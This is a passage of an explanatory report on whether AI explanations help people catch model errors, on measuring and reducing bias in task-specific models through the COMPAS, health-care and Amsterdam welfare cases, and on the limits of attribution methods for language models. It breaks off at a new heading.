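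*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explaining the AI's answers nor showing its confidence made a significant difference.

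Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered more. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 below the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. In one experiment on classifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

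The meta-analysis can't show that explanations are always useless. It averages over many kinds of explanation, and the average could be near zero because some helped and others did harm. The experiments also varied widely, and most of that variation is unexplained. Still, an organisation that adds explanations to a decision tool has no good reason to assume they will improve decisions.

### When explanations make checking cheaper

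Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often over-rely on a model because checking its answers is too much work. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have little reason to read it. An explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking the answer much easier than doing the task from scratch.

In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could discover the mistake.

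The highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance in small or medium mazes. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Solving such a maze alone is slow, but tracing a highlighted line is fairly quick. A written version of the same route ("left, up, right…") did not help in mazes of any size. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version.

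Over-reliance was also lower when participants earned 50 cents for each correct answer instead of one cent. A loan officer whose manager rewards only the number of files completed might likewise ignore even a good explanation.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case for explanations. A route through a wall is certainly wrong, and the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with such a route. A SHAP chart for a refused loan has no comparably clear sign of error. It might show that debt lowered the score by a lot, but that would also be true of many correct refusals.

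### Explanations written by language models

Language models usually justify their answers in fluent, readable prose without being asked. These justifications are arguments that the answer is correct rather than reports of how the model produced it. They could still help people catch mistakes, because a reader may recognise a bad argument.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Some came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, and some with both. The final column below averages people's accuracy when Theta was right and their accuracy when it was wrong.

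| Theta's response | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they saw only the answer, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations led people to accept more of both and made them more confident, including when the answer was wrong. Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources cancelled most of the reduction in wrong answers accepted.

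Few people used the sources much, and 189 of the 308 never clicked on one. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked were right only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with.

Contradictions within an explanation were a more effective warning. One explanation put more than two thirds of South Americans in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, so a reader who relies on contradictions will miss most mistakes.

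Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. People were better at judging the answers when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence. Fluency may have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who don't study an explanation closely may judge it by its fluency, though their experiment did not vary fluency separately.

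Other experiments used problems that readers could not solve themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates answers to questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones. These figures rose to 74% and 58% for people who also saw a one-sided explanation, and were 68% and 47% for those who saw arguments both for and against the answer.

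The paper concludes that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong. This is promising, but each group had 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so the drop in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54% to 47%, could well be chance. The paper also warns that a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering, persuades people whether or not it is correct. Its figures don't support this, because people who read the chain of thought accepted more right answers (75%) and the same share of wrong ones (54%).

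Designers also can't rely on what users prefer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted errors in reasoning by GPT-5 and asked 50 people to find them. The most popular format stated a plan and then carried it out, but people using it found only 57% of the errors and wrongly flagged 19% of correct examples. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they found 95% and wrongly flagged 8%. The sample was small, and the planted errors were ones readers could check, such as a wrong sum or a premise that contradicted the question.

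The most favourable recent result comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used LSAT questions. Explanations by a language model raised people's accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. People more often accepted right advice (89.2%, up from 62.5%) and recovered from wrong advice (47.5%, up from 27.5%). It is unclear why Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit on the same kind of question. The quality of the writing may matter, since explanations by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5% in the newer study. But in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and did not significantly change how often people rejected wrong advice.

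People can also learn from experience how far to trust a model. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance on a language model to suit its accuracy within a few rounds when researchers told them the correct answer each time. Outside the laboratory, such feedback is often slow or absent, as in lending.

### What a reader needs in order to check

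*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) proposes that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets someone verify the model's answer. This accounts for many of the results, though not the conflicting ones on LSAT questions. The proposal implies that checking an explanation must take less effort than working out the answer, and that the reader must know enough to judge it. The highlighted maze met both conditions. The exam questions were hard to solve, but for most participants the explanations were just as hard to judge. Clinicians knew what healthy lungs look like, but a heatmap of the bones gave them no quick way to check a diagnosis of pneumonia.

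Fok and Weld argue that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the method of explanation, but some parts of a task may. If the bank's scoring model rejects an applicant because of two late payments, a loan officer can look up the payments in a minute and ask the applicant about them. She has no comparable way to check that income should get 0.25 of the credit for a score.

The same applies to the language model that summarises loan files. If it puts a page number beside each figure, the officer can compare the stated income with the payslip. But page numbers only help her check what the summary includes. If the model has left out a second loan, every statement in the summary may still be correct, and she will discover the omission only by reading the file herself.

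## How is bias reduced in a model with one task, and how far does that get?

To find out whether a loan-scoring model makes more mistakes about immigrants than about other applicants, a bank has to compare many predictions with what happened later, separately for each group, because a loan officer can't see the difference by reading one file at a time. For a task-specific model, this comparison takes only simple arithmetic, and developers have several ways to narrow the gaps they find. But there is more than one way to measure a gap, and narrowing it by one measure often widens it by another.

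### Hiding the group from the model

The simplest idea for reducing bias is to leave race or sex out of the inputs. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and consider it ineffective, because other inputs can reveal the group. A US postcode, for example, is a strong clue to race and income.

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes a dispute over the Apple Card, in which married couples noticed that the wives had much lower credit limits than their husbands. Goldman Sachs, which managed the card, replied that it did not base decisions on gender. Even if that was true, only a comparison of outcomes could show whether men and women who were equally likely to repay got the same limits.

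### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns COMPAS, the secret risk score that Rudin contrasted with a three-rule model. In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked which of them had a new arrest within two years. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction of a new arrest, which is called a flag below. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* includes these counts:

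| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |

The common group fairness measures all come from these four counts. Demographic parity requires a model to flag the same share of each group. COMPAS flagged 59% of black defendants (2,174 of 3,696) and 35% of white defendants (854 of 2,454), so it did not meet this standard.

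Equalised odds, Hardt and colleagues' term for equal error rates, requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate each to be the same across groups. The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest whom the model flagged, was 45% for black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest whom the model failed to flag, was 28% for black defendants and 48% for white defendants. ProPublica concluded from these gaps that the score was biased against black people.

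Equal predictive value requires a flag to be right equally often in each group. The share of flags that are right, called the positive predictive value (PPV), was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which is fairly close.

Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, based its defence on this kind of accuracy. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* summarises Northpointe's argument that ProPublica had used statistics that ignored how often each group reoffends, and that the score was equally accurate for both groups.

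Both sides had calculated correctly, but they were answering different questions. A judge who sees a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is the PPV. A defendant who isn't going to reoffend wants to know how likely she is to be wrongly flagged, which is the false positive rate.

### Why the measures conflict

Several research groups then asked whether a better score could satisfy both sides. Four of them, working independently, concluded that it could not, as ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* recounts. The shortest demonstration comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and consists of one identity:

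FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. The identity follows from the definitions, so it holds for any yes/no prediction, whether a computer or a judge makes it.

Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In one group, 500 people reoffend (p = 0.5). The model misses 200 of them and flags the other 300. Since 60% of its flags are right, it must flag 500 people in total, 200 of them wrongly. Those 200 come from the 500 people who don't reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%.

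In the other group, 300 people reoffend (p = 0.3). The model flags 300 people, 180 correctly and 120 wrongly. Since 700 people don't reoffend, the false positive rate is 120/700, or about 17%. A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the model flags the same share of reoffenders in both. Yet someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged if she belongs to the group with the higher base rate.

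The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the model makes no mistakes. Neither was true in Broward County, where 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants were arrested again.

A court therefore has to decide which measure to give up. Chouldechova calculated that equalising the false positive rates as well as the PPVs would mean missing about 70% of black reoffenders. She suggested that letting the PPVs differ, by using a different cut-off for each group, may sometimes be better. When she reinterpreted the scores so that they were wrong equally often about both groups, the PPV stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants. However, the identity implies that lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white rate of 23% this way would increase the share of black reoffenders missed from 28% to about half.

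The gap in false positive rates matters most when a flag leads to a harsher penalty. If every flag added a year to a sentence, then among defendants who would not reoffend, black defendants would serve about two and a half months more on average than white defendants (0.21 × 12 months). Differences in criminal history explain only part of this gap. Among defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

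All these figures count new arrests rather than new crimes, and no choice of measure can correct for that. Chouldechova notes that US police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in the latest statistics then available. If police catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, even the base rates are misleading. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found an important error in ProPublica's two-year samples, so the exact numbers deserve some caution, although the identity doesn't depend on them.

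Broward County officials said that neither ProPublica's findings nor the research that followed had led them to change how they used the scores.

### Changing the data, the training or the cut-off

Once an organisation has chosen a measure, it can try to narrow the gap at three points: before training, during training or afterwards.

Developers can reduce bias before training by changing the data. A common method is reweighting, which makes some records count for more than others. Suppose a bank has records of 800 borrowers born in the country, of whom 640 repaid (80%), and 200 born abroad, of whom 100 repaid (50%). Overall, 74% repaid. The bank could count each foreign-born borrower who repaid as 1.48 people and each who defaulted as 0.52. It would count each borrower born in the country who repaid as 0.925 people and each who defaulted as 1.3. Both groups would then have a weighted repayment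 rate of 74%. A model trained on the weighted records is less likely to treat foreign birth, or anything correlated with it, as a sign of risk.

Reweighting works with any type of model, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that such methods often come without strong guarantees about how much accuracy will be lost. The bank's records alone can't show whether the 80% and 50% reflect a real difference in people's ability to repay or past mistreatment, such as worse loan terms for immigrants. If the difference in ability is real, reweighting trains the model on a false picture of who repays. If the gap comes from mistreatment, the reweighted data may be closer to how people would repay under fair terms.

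During training, the developer can add a penalty for unfairness. An ordinary model learns by making its prediction error as small as possible. A constrained model minimises something like this instead:

prediction error + λ × gap between groups

The developer can choose any measure for the gap, and the number λ (lambda) sets how much accuracy to give up to reduce it. With λ at zero, the gap has no effect on training. This method requires control over the training process, which a bank that buys its model from a supplier doesn't have, and it can take much more computing time.

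After training, the organisation can leave the model unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group. Hardt and colleagues showed how to choose the cut-offs that satisfy a given fairness measure with the smallest loss. They tried this on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, for an imaginary lender that makes money on a group of borrowers only if at least 82% of them don't default.

| Rule | What must be equal across racial groups | Share of maximum profit |
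|---|---|---|
| Maximum profit | Nothing | 100% |
| Race-blind | The cut-off score | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | Share of non-defaulters who qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | Share of non-defaulters who qualify, and share of defaulters who qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants who qualify | 69.8% |

The race-blind rule costs the lender almost nothing, but under it black people who would repay are much less likely to qualify than white people who would. Equal opportunity removes that difference and costs the lender about 7% of its profit. Demographic parity costs about four times as much, because in some groups the lender has to approve many people who will default, and in others it has to refuse many who would repay.

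Equalised odds is expensive for a different reason. The scores predicted default less accurately for minority groups than for white people, and the rule makes the lender treat everyone as if their scores were as uninformative as those of the group that is hardest to predict. The lender must also use a lottery to decide which applicants with scores between two cut-offs qualify.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in making the lender bear the losses from its poor predictions. Under the profit-maximising rule, a lender has little reason to improve its predictions for a small group, even though creditworthy members of that group are refused loans as a result. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions reduce the lender's own profit, and it can limit that loss by collecting better data.

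The obvious objection to separate cut-offs is that two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their race. Chouldechova told ProPublica that to create equal outcomes, "You would have to treat people differently." Anti-discrimination law may forbid separate cut-offs, which also require the organisation to know each applicant's group when it decides.

### Which method works best?

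*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* states that intervening during training typically gives the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but the largest experiment on the question suggests otherwise. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) compared 20 combinations of learning algorithms and fairness methods by training 11,000 models, mostly on US census data with tasks such as predicting income or employment. Setting a separate cut-off for each group on the most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of inequality in error rates.

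Earlier studies had often found the opposite. Cruz and Hardt think this is because many of them compared a new method built on a good model with cut-offs applied to a worse one, or required exactly equal error rates from the cut-offs but only roughly equal rates from the new method. To measure how good the underlying models were, Cruz and Hardt took each constrained model and chose the cut-offs that made it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. They then compared all the methods at the same level of inequality.

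Methods that changed the data did poorly in this experiment, and one training method took about ten times as long to run as the same model without it. The result applies to equal error rates and to data in tables, the form of most credit and benefits data. Cruz and Hardt did not test images or text.

Developers don't seem to have followed this advice. In *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025), 44.8% of the GitHub projects examined intervened during training and 37.9% changed the data. Adjusting outputs after training was the least common. Legal worries about separate cut-offs could be one reason.

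Whatever the method, the gap between groups can shrink without anyone being better off. A bank that refuses 30% of foreign-born applicants and 15% of others could achieve demographic parity by refusing 30% of both groups. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) cites a study of image and language tasks in which the methods improved fairness by harming the best-off group without helping the worst-off. An organisation should therefore look at the results for each group as well as the gap between them.

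The measures also can't show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this with two constructed cases. In one, a lender's score uses the language an applicant speaks at home as a stand-in for race. In the other, the score uses only wealth, which differs between races but does determine who repays. Most people would judge these scores very differently. Yet the scores, repayments and racial groups can have the same statistics in both cases, so no test that uses only these three can distinguish them. To choose a remedy, someone has to investigate what the model predicts and where its data came from.

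### A health-care model that predicted the wrong thing

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had the data for such an investigation. US health systems run programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complex needs. These programmes are expensive, so many health systems use commercial algorithms to decide who should get a place. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

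The researchers studied one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, where it scored 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether they would benefit. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

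Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Those at the threshold for automatic identification had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure.

The cause was the label, the outcome that the developer had trained the algorithm to predict. The hospital wanted to know who would be sickest, but the algorithm predicted who would cost the most. Sicker people tend to cost more because they need more care, but Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients contribute to this difference.

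A standard fairness test of the algorithm's cost predictions would have found almost no bias. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Because the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each model predicted.

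| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Training the model to predict illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, so whether it lost accuracy depends on which patients the programme is meant to find.

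The researchers also simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is much higher than any of the new models achieved, probably in part because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses rather than predictions.

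When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this label on past data, and the manufacturer had not yet deployed a new version when the paper appeared.

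Doctors made many of the enrolment decisions, so they could have corrected for the bias in the scores, but they did so only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made their share 18.3%, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

This repair needed none of the usual fairness methods, such as a penalty in training or a separate cut-off for Black patients. But it required someone who knew enough about American health care to realise that spending is a poor measure of illness, and who had medical records to check the scores against.

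### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam used almost every safeguard on its model and still failed. The city wanted software to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job its staff did by hand. It hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of incorrect applications, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reported on the project, and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published a detailed analysis of the model.

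The model, Smart Check, was an explainable boosting machine, a readable type of generalised additive model like the one Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. It had 15 inputs, none of which was gender, race or another legally protected characteristic. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. The city was also unusually open. It gave Lighthouse Reports the code and documents as soon as they were requested, whereas Lighthouse had fought for more than a year to get similar material elsewhere.

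The training data were a weaker point. They came from past investigations, in which staff had judged subjectively which applications deserved a closer look. More than half of the training examples were labelled "investigation worthy", although staff flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients in practice.

Before putting the model into use, the city tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results again depended heavily on the choice of measure.

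| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by every measure except the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants. The city chose the measure in the last row to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western nationality. The staff's own decisions had been biased differently, leading to more wrongful investigations of women than of men.

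The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to others, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. On the same test data, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew, and so did the disadvantage of full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. The city stated in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than current practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

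From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all incoming applications. New biases appeared, mostly in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly better than the staff at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city shelved it in late November 2023.

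The model probably flagged too many people because it had learned from data in which most cases deserved investigation, which made its cut-off too low for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports considers this easy to fix, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records with Lighthouse Reports, so the city ran the tests itself and returned totals, and it could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. And because the model had replaced the staff's screening during the pilot, nobody could tell whether the staff would have done better over those three months.

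The model's readability did not prevent the failure. Anyone with access to the model could see how each of the 15 inputs affected the score, but not how many people from each group would apply that summer or how investigators would judge them. The city found the problem because it kept measuring after launch, and it was willing to stop the pilot. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

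Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* (2026), argues that people can only really establish discrimination after it has occurred. She recommends dealing with its deeper causes instead of adding "some optimization on top". The health-care case supports her, because changing the label addressed the cause of the bias. Amsterdam's weights, by contrast, adjusted for a pattern in old data without anyone knowing what had produced it.

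### What a successful repair needs

Obermeyer and colleagues worked under favourable conditions. The algorithm was used only to help decide which patients to consider for extra care. The hospital had recorded patients' self-reported race, and its medical records showed how ill each patient was. The researchers and the manufacturer used the same definition of fairness, under which patients with the same score should be equally sick.

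Amsterdam had one decision to make, known groups and a definition of fairness chosen in advance, but no independent measure of the outcome. An application counted as worth investigating if an investigator thought so, and the model had learned from earlier judgements of the same kind. In Broward County the measure of the outcome was also doubtful, and there was no agreement on what fairness meant. Better statistics could not have settled that disagreement, because the two sides were willing to accept different errors.

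The bank's credit score could come close to meeting all these conditions if the bank recorded its applicants' groups and chose a measure, because the score serves one decision and repayment is a fairly objective outcome. Anthis and colleagues argue that a general-purpose language model cannot satisfy such measures across all its uses.

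## Why are these methods said not to carry over to general-purpose models?

The bank can explain its credit score and measure the score's bias because the model turns a fixed list of inputs into a single number, which the bank can later compare with repayments. The language model that summarises loan files has no fixed list of inputs, and it writes a different text for each file. Many researchers conclude that methods designed for models like the credit score won't work for language models. They are partly right, but they often treat separate problems as one: a language model can do many tasks, it is too large for anyone to understand fully, and its developer may keep the details secret.

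### Counting the possible outputs

Patro and colleagues base their argument on the "degree of freedom in output", the largest number of values in a system's output that can vary independently for a given input. A classifier with n classes has a degree of freedom of n − 1. A model that either approves or refuses a loan has one, because it refuses every applicant it doesn't approve. A program that summarises a 40-sentence file by copying out a set number of sentences has 39. This program may leave out something important, but it can't write a sentence that isn't in the file.

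A bank can consider both outcomes of a loan decision in advance, but not every reply that a language model might give. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰⁰, possible strings of 200 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, but the rest include an accurate summary of an applicant's file, a summary that invents a second job, and an insult to the applicant. Patro and colleagues think this range of possible outputs explains why hallucinations, insults and similar risks are worse in general-purpose systems.

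The mathematics behind this argument is loose. Patro and colleagues derive the degree of freedom for several task-specific systems but not for language models, whose possible responses they call "usually uncountably infinite". But a model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has a finite number of possible responses.

The count also depends on how one describes the output. The rule for classifiers gives about 20 million (200 × 99,999) if each of the 200 tokens is a separate choice, but 10¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1 if the whole reply is a single choice among all possible strings. Patro and colleagues class search engines as task-specific, yet a search engine that covers a billion documents has a degree of freedom of almost a billion, which is 50 times the lower figure for the language model.

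The ability to inspect and remove possible outputs beforehand may matter more. The operator of a search engine can find a page with instructions for making nerve gas and delete it from the index. Patro and colleagues point out that a developer has no comparably reliable way to delete what a language model learned in training. Safety training and filters help, but users can sometimes get around them by disguising the request.

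### Explaining a sequence

To apply a feature attribution method such as SHAP to a language model, someone has to decide what the inputs are and which output to explain.

Single tokens are awkward inputs because they often mean little on their own, so researchers have tried larger pieces of text. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) adapts the idea behind LIME by altering parts of the prompt, the text the model receives. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) attributes outputs to whole sentences.

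The output is harder to define. A language model calculates the probability of a reply one token at a time:

p(reply | prompt) = p(y₁ | prompt) × p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × p(y₃ | prompt, y₁, y₂) × …

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply. The model outputs each token, then uses it as an input for every later token.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) illustrates the difficulty using a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Much of what helped the model predict "noir" was "Le chien est", the words it had just generated, but the part of the prompt that "noir" came from is "black". Both attributions are correct, but they answer different questions, and someone who confuses the questions will misread them.

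Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions, using a small public language model that gave short answers. When all the text could receive credit, 36% went to markers that format the conversation, 29% to the model's own earlier tokens, 25% to the question and 10% to the standing instructions. When only the prompt could receive credit, nearly half of the five highest-ranked prompt tokens changed.

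Suppose the bank's model writes that an applicant has a second job, although the file doesn't mention one. An attribution might assign most of the influence to earlier words in the summary, and an engineer might conclude that the file had no effect. But a sentence in the file about weekend shifts could still have caused the mistake. To find out, the engineer has to hold the earlier words fixed and test which parts of the file made "second job" more likely.

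Randomness is another complication, because language models usually choose each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce different replies. In *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025) write that saliency maps and attribution methods fail for language models because the models are too complex, and that the models' output can change from one run to the next.

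Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, worked out how this randomness affects Shapley values. In their experiments they removed parts of the prompt, ran the model again, and scored each new reply by its similarity to the reply to the full prompt. Suppose the prompt has two paragraphs, A and B, and v is the similarity score. If A comes first, the credits are:

A: v(A) − v(neither)

B: v(A and B) − v(A)

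The two v(A) terms cancel, so the credits add up to the whole change from v(neither) to v(A and B). But if the model writes a new reply for each calculation, v(A) might be 0.6 in one and 0.7 in the other, and their sum will be off by 0.1. Naudot and colleagues solve this by saving each reply and reusing it. The credits then add up, but a different set of replies could give different credits. Averaging over many replies would make the credits more stable but require generating more replies.

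A prompt with 20 parts already has about a million combinations (2²⁰), and the language model must be run once for each. To reduce the number of runs, Naudot and colleagues calculated the credits within a small window of neighbouring parts and moved the window along the prompt. With a window of three parts, a 20-part prompt needs at most 144 runs. However, the credits may no longer sum to the total, and two parts that contribute equally can get different credit.

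The bank could remove most of the randomness by making the model always pick the most likely token, if the supplier allows this. Some variation might remain. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) lists hardware among the causes of unstable output and cites evidence that larger models are not necessarily more stable.

### Do the adapted methods work?

Researchers usually test an attribution by deleting the parts of the prompt that received the most credit and checking whether the original reply becomes less likely. In Nguyen's experiment, deleting tokens in order of credit had more effect than deleting them in random order for 91% of the output tokens tested. Mesinovic and colleagues' claim that attribution fails for language models therefore seems too strong, at least for short answers. But doing better than random deletion is a low standard for an explanation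 that a bank might rely on.

Nguyen used integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes the input from a blank to the real text and adds up each token's effect along the way. In theory, these effects add up to the total change in the output, but they missed it by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps. The model sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, and its choice of sub-networks kept changing as the input changed. When Nguyen held that choice fixed, the gap fell to 17%. The size of the gap was only weakly related to how well the token ranking did in the deletion test, so the method can still be useful when the effects don't add up as the theory says they should.

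*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence from the prompt through the text the model has already written. In the second job example, this could pass credit from the earlier words of the summary back to the sentence about weekend shifts. The method did better than simpler attribution in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, by 11% on average. Both models in those comparisons had 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small for a language model. There is less evidence for some other methods. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which calculates credit from the model's own token probabilities, used only seven prompts.

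Deletion tests can also mislead, because a language model may draw on its training to write much the same sentence after a researcher has deleted the source. *Sentence-Level Attribution* found that this limited the measured effect of deletion for every method it tested on a set of biographies. The problem should be smaller for a loan file, since the model is unlikely to have memorised the applicant's income.

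*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) identifies another flaw in some faithfulness tests, which use a token's score to set the probability of keeping that token in the prompt. If a method gives higher scores on average, more of the prompt remains, and the method can look more faithful than it is. The paper proposes a test that controls for how much of the prompt remains.

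Attributions can also change when the model hardly does. In one experiment, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten versions of a language model by slightly altering its weights, then ranked the tokens in test sentences by the attention each version gave them. For 88% of 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens, the order flipped more than 10% of the time. The paper calls its evidence on language models preliminary. Its main result is that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This limit also applies to a credit score based on income and debt. The instability in the language models was similar to that of SHAP on tabular data with moderately correlated inputs.

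### Checking a summary

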